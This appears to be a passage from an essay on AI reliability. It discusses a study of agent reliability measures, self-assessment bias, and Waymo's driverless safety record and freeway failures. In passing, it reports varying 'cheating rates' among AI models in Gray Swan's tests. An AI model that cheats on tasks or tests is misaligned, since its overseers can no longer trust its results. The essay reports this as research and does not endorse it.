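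In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues broke reliability down into twelve measures. Some cover consistency (whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task). Others cover robustness to changes such as a reworded request, how well the agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm those failures do. They tested 14 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

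The models in that study predate the rapid progress of 2026, so its scores are out of date, but the distinction still matters, especially for self-assessment. Hong found that the newer models preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent with that bias will often fail to ask for help when it needs it. The wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates also suggests that more capable models are not automatically safer.

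### Driving

Nobody has written a full specification of good driving. Traffic law sets speed limits and right-of-way rules, but it also requires drivers to take reasonable care, which depends on the road, the weather and everyone else nearby. Driving also fails Karpathy's conditions for practice, because a car on a public road can't undo a crash and try again, as a coding agent can after a failed attempt. A simulator allows repeated attempts, but their value depends on how accurately it models the road.

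Nobody can specify good driving, but people can count injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is strong evidence of high average reliability, and it counts against any claim that AI can be reliable only where checking is easy. But it took a long time to achieve, since Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Even 270 million miles is too few to settle how the cars compare on deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven that distance.

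On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include these failures.

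A rule that a car must not enter a closed road is easy to write, but "closed" is harder to define, because a driver may have to infer it from a row of cones or a patrol car moving slowly across the lanes. When a human driver misjudges a closure, other drivers usually don't repeat the mistake. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one misjudges a closure, the next one can too, as happened in California.
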